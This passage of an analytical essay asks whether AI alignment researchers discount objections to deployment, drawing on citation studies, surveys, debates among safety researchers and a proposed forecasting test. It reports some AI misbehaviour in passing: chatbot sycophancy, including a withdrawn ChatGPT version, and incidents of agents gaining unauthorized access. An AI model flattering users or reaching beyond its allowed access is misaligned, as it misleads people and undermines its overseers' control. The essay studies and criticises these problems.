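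Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that fear of future catastrophe obscures present harm. Only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers did so. The low figure for safety is not evidence of respect, because researchers who think a subject is unimportant usually say nothing about it.

"Disengaged" is a loaded word for what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, which a score can't detect. About a fifth of the disengaged papers are about robustness, such as whether a system still works when someone tampers with its input. A paper on that subject may have no reason to discuss labour rights, yet it gets the same label as a paper that evaluates a hiring tool and ignores research on discrimination. It would also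 help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other. A disengagement rate of 95.4% would be unremarkable if, for example, only 5% of papers on cancer drugs engaged with research on how hospitals are run.

The scoring was less reliable than it appears from the final figures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own scores when they found the explanation convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are not an independent check, because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

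These errors probably don't affect the main result. Even if the model had missed half of the engaged papers, about 91% of papers would still be disengaged. The errors matter much more for comparisons between the small categories, where reclassifying a dozen papers could change the results considerably.

The choice of material matters more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research and so seems the most likely to engage with deployment objections. They also left out forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers argue about what their field should do. Posts there might engage with the objections more than the papers do, or show more open contempt for them.

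The most important finding for deployment objections is that participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to design or judge it, were "almost entirely absent" from the safety papers. Some papers in both fields do ask stakeholders what a safe system would require. Researchers who work with nurses in this way will hear their objections even without looking for them, while an alignment researcher who doesn't is likely to hear of the problem on the night shift only if someone else writes about it.

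When the fields do engage, they often raise the same doubts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concerns about whether the evidence for safety claims is good enough in about three-quarters of the engaged papers from each field. Ethics researchers complain that benchmarks don't define what they measure, while safety researchers complain that a probe meant to detect whether a model's statement is true may be detecting something else, such as whether it contains the word "not". A language model did this coding too, and nobody checked it against independent human judgement.

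### Why separation is weak evidence

Both studies could have had much the same results even if alignment researchers gave every deployment objection the weight it deserved. If they worked on other problems, they would still write few papers with ethics researchers and rarely cite them. Separation is a good reason to look for discounting, because people who never talk to critics are presumably more likely to misjudge them, but it doesn't show that anyone has misjudged a particular objection.

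Both studies also measure contact with ethics researchers rather than with people who object to deployment. A nurses' association, for example, doesn't usually publish at computer science conferences, so an alignment researcher could read every ethics paper and miss nurses' objections about the night shift. A colleague who reads no ethics papers might hear those objections every week from the company's hospital customers.

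Research topics are more direct evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before deployment, while attention to problems such as bias declined. Only 4% of company papers covered high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright.

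The figure for universities was 6%, so companies were only slightly worse. Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. A company has a commercial reason not to publish research showing that its product harms people. A university researcher may be eager to do that research but unable to get the data, because the companies hold the records of how people use their systems. These explanations have very different implications, since a researcher who can't get the hospital's logs isn't discounting the nurses' objections.

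The companies have the logs, so they can't offer the same excuse. But they may study deployed systems without publishing the results, and Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves, so published papers are a poor guide to what a company's researchers know. Strauss and colleagues also found papers on high-stakes areas by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss a paper that discusses patients only in its later sections.

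### What researchers say they worry about

Surveys could show whether alignment researchers know about deployment objections and rate them as unimportant, but most available surveys cover broader groups. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). AI researchers in general seem to care a good deal about how people use AI. But alignment researchers are a small part of that group, and many chose their field because they were worried about catastrophe.

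*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They expected the most severe harm over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Some of these risks concern both camps, since ethics researchers have warned about concentrated power and false information for years. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

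A low ranking in such a survey would show only that experts think the harm is less severe than the others. The experts might still be right about how often it happens. To detect discounting, researchers would have to ask them about particular objections and compare their answers with what happened.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports data from about 125 alignment researchers on subjects including their personalities and their views on alignment. A similar survey could ask respondents to explain a few well-known deployment objections in their own words. Respondents who couldn't explain an objection would probably not have read much about it, whatever they said about its importance.

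### The argument inside the field

Some of the strongest criticism of technical safety research comes from people who work on AI safety. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and for what. A model that reliably obeys its user will also obey someone who wants help building a dangerous AI system. Tools for understanding how a model works internally help developers find faults, but also help them build more powerful models sooner.

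Critch adds that progress in alignment almost always speeds up AI development, because a model that does what customers want is easier to sell. He wants researchers to work out explicitly how companies, governments and users are likely to apply their results, which is what he means by a social model. He doesn't conclude that people should stop working on alignment, and he thinks faster development could sometimes make the world safer.

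If Critch is right, deployment objections are useful to alignment researchers even when they concern mundane matters such as staffing. A researcher who develops a method for making a model attach warnings to uncertain answers may assume that a nurse will read the warning and check the answer. The nurses' association can tell her that nobody will do this at three in the morning. Without that information, she can't reasonably claim that the method protects patients, even if she can show that it works on the model.

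Researchers cannot predict every use of a new technique, and would never publish anything if they had to. But they can often make a rough forecast, which is much better than none. A technique can also do more good than harm on average even if some people misuse it.

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the alignment researcher David Krueger describes how partial success at alignment could make matters worse. People have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to tempt them to deploy it before it is trustworthy. He calls this stage the "ditch of danger". A hospital that would reject a program that gave absurd advice might buy one that was usually right and rely on it too much.

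Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, made a broader complaint in a March 2025 LessWrong post. He argued that solving alignment would be enough to make AI safe only if AI's wider effects on society could not cause a catastrophe and the people controlling AI were reliably responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which mostly does what its operators intend. Power stations rarely fail catastrophically, and the bombs would work, but the world remains in danger of nuclear war because of its institutions. He suggested that safety researchers focus on alignment partly because they are trained to solve technical problems. He also thought this focus suits AI companies because it presents the AI, rather than the company, as the danger.

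Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that hardly anyone in the field believes alignment is sufficient. He regards it as necessary, and said that the researchers he knows also talk constantly about governance and competition between developers. He compared alignment research to inventing more secure laboratories, which he considers worthwhile even though a virology institute in Wuhan studies dangerous viruses under inadequate precautions. In his view, some people should design safer laboratories while others campaign for scientists to use them.

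Casper answered that he was judging researchers by how they act, and that much of the community acts as if alignment were enough. Byrnes then listed actions that suggested otherwise, such as the decision by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, to leave technical alignment for governance. He added that if Casper counted only people who do technical alignment as the community, then by definition they spend their time on it.

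Byrnes has the stronger argument here, because a person's job is a poor guide to what they think is important. We wouldn't conclude that a heart surgeon discounts traffic accidents, for example. Their more substantial disagreement is over whether better alignment is necessary. Casper doubts that it is, because he thinks current methods are probably good enough. Later incidents, such as those in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access, make this harder to believe.

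Another commenter on Casper's post agreed with much of his view but worked on technical safety because they could contribute most there, and gave almost all of their donations to AI governance. They suspected, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around San Francisco were in a similar position. If so, these researchers leave the social side of safety to others but help fund it.

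Another commenter expected systems much smarter than people to transform institutions within a few decades, which would make most present concerns about institutions obsolete. Someone who believes this has a reason to rank the nurses' objection low even if it's correct, but that reason depends on the forecast being right. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations will change slowly however capable AI becomes, hospitals will have night shifts and overworked nurses for a long time.

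Leaving an objection to others also works only if one of them deals with it. An alignment researcher may assume that the regulator is investigating the nurses' complaint, while the regulator assumes that the developer has tested for it. Some researchers have tried to prevent such gaps. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a workshop where AI safety researchers met people who work on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its co-organiser, the philosopher Seth Lazar, argued that setting goals such as safety takes both deep technical work and an understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. The workshop shows that some people in both communities want such contact, though a single event can't show that it is common.

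### Did sycophancy come from users or from researchers?

If alignment researchers were ignoring objections to deployment, they would probably take up some problems only after users had complained for years. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with people, looks like a good candidate. Strauss and colleagues cite it as a dangerous side effect that alignment research overlooked, and OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

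Alignment researchers had identified sycophancy and a likely cause of it well before the release. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's own views back to them. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which suggested that training on human ratings could make the problem worse. OpenAI later thought something similar had happened with users' thumbs-up ratings. It still had no test for sycophancy when it decided to go ahead, so in this case the people who made the deployment decision failed to act on alignment research.

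Deployment did add evidence about what flattery does to a vulnerable person over weeks of conversation. The division between AI safety and AI ethics may have made those effects harder to foresee. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class sycophancy as a safety topic and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics topic. A safety researcher might measure whether a chatbot agrees with a false statement, and an ethics researcher might study whether lonely people come to depend on it. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person every evening raises both problems, and researchers in either field could miss how one worsens the other even if they gave every objection due weight.

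A better example would be a problem that users or workers raised first, that alignment researchers dismissed, and that later proved serious. One clear example would not be enough, because researchers in every field dismiss some warnings that turn out to be right. The evidence would have to show that alignment researchers dismiss warnings from users and workers more often than the warnings' record justifies.

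### Measuring discounting directly

Researchers could use forecasts to test whether alignment researchers discount deployment objections. They would collect 200 objections to particular AI deployments, including some from disputes that never reached the newspapers, and turn each into a testable claim, such as "staff will accept the system's advice without checking it in most cases". They would then remove the objectors' names and ask alignment researchers, ethics researchers and people from neither field how likely each claim was to prove correct. The cases should be obscure or still open, so that participants can't answer from memory.

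Suppose 40% of the claims prove correct, and that alignment researchers had put the average chance at 25% while ethics researchers had put it at 60%. The alignment researchers would have discounted the objections, but the ethics researchers would have made a larger error in the other direction. A hospital would do better to consult both groups than to rely on either one.

The study should also include warnings from AI safety researchers, such as claims that a particular model would bypass its restrictions. If 40% of these warnings also proved correct and alignment researchers again estimated 25%, they would be sceptical of warnings in general. They would be discounting deployment objections in particular only if they judged their own field's warnings more accurately.

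Some objections that prove correct matter more than others, so the researchers would also need to record how much harm each objection concerned. With 200 cases, the share that proved correct would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so they could detect a gap like the one between 25% and 40% but not a slight bias.
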